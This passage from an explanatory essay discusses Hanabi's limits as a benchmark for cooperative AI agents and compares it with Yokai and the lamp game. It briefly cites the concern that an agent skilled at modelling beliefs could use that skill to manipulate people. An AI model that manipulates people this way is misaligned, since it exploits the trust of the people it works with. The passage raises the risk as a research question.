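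A two-player Hanabi agent has at most 20 moves to choose from, while Yokai agents have 1,000 to 3,000, although many of these are illegal at any given moment. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also point out that Hanabi's hints are always true, that each hidden card has a fixed place in a hand, and that players never have to decide when they know enough to stop.

All players share one score, so Hanabi can't test how an agent behaves when its interests partly conflict with its partner's. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) treats games of pure common interest as one part of a wider field that includes such conflicts. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that models other people's beliefs well could use this ability to manipulate them, but Hanabi gives it no reason to do so.

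Players also can't talk freely. They can repair some misunderstandings, as H-Group players do when they give a hint to correct a false impression, but this uses up a token, and nobody can ask what a hint meant. In most teamwork people would just ask, so an agent that is good at guessing from a few signals may have little advantage over one that asks good questions.

The usual defence of Hanabi's simplifications is that a test should isolate one difficulty. Siu and colleagues defend the ban on conversation because it lets them study only how people react to an agent's moves. The same argument applies to the shared score, which rules out conflicting goals as an explanation when a team fails.

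Gessler and colleagues reject part of this reply. They argue that Hanabi mixes so many difficulties that it is hard to study any one of them, that training takes a lot of computation, and that the agents' behaviour is hard to interpret. A low score can come from bad memory, poor card counting or a clash of codes. The lamp game, which came out of Hanabi research and was designed to be simpler than Hanabi, has only a few moves and shows a clash of codes much more clearly. Gessler and colleagues built a longer version of it into OvercookedV2.

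They also warn that researchers may tune their methods to a single game. Yokai supports this concern, since methods that nearly solve cross-play in two-player Hanabi still leave large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores in Yokai. Ruhdorfer and colleagues recommend testing in several games with different structures. A harder game isn't necessarily a better test, though. With four players, none of the methods they tried learned even the small version of Yokai well in self-play, so a low score with strangers would show only that the agents hadn't learned to play the game well.
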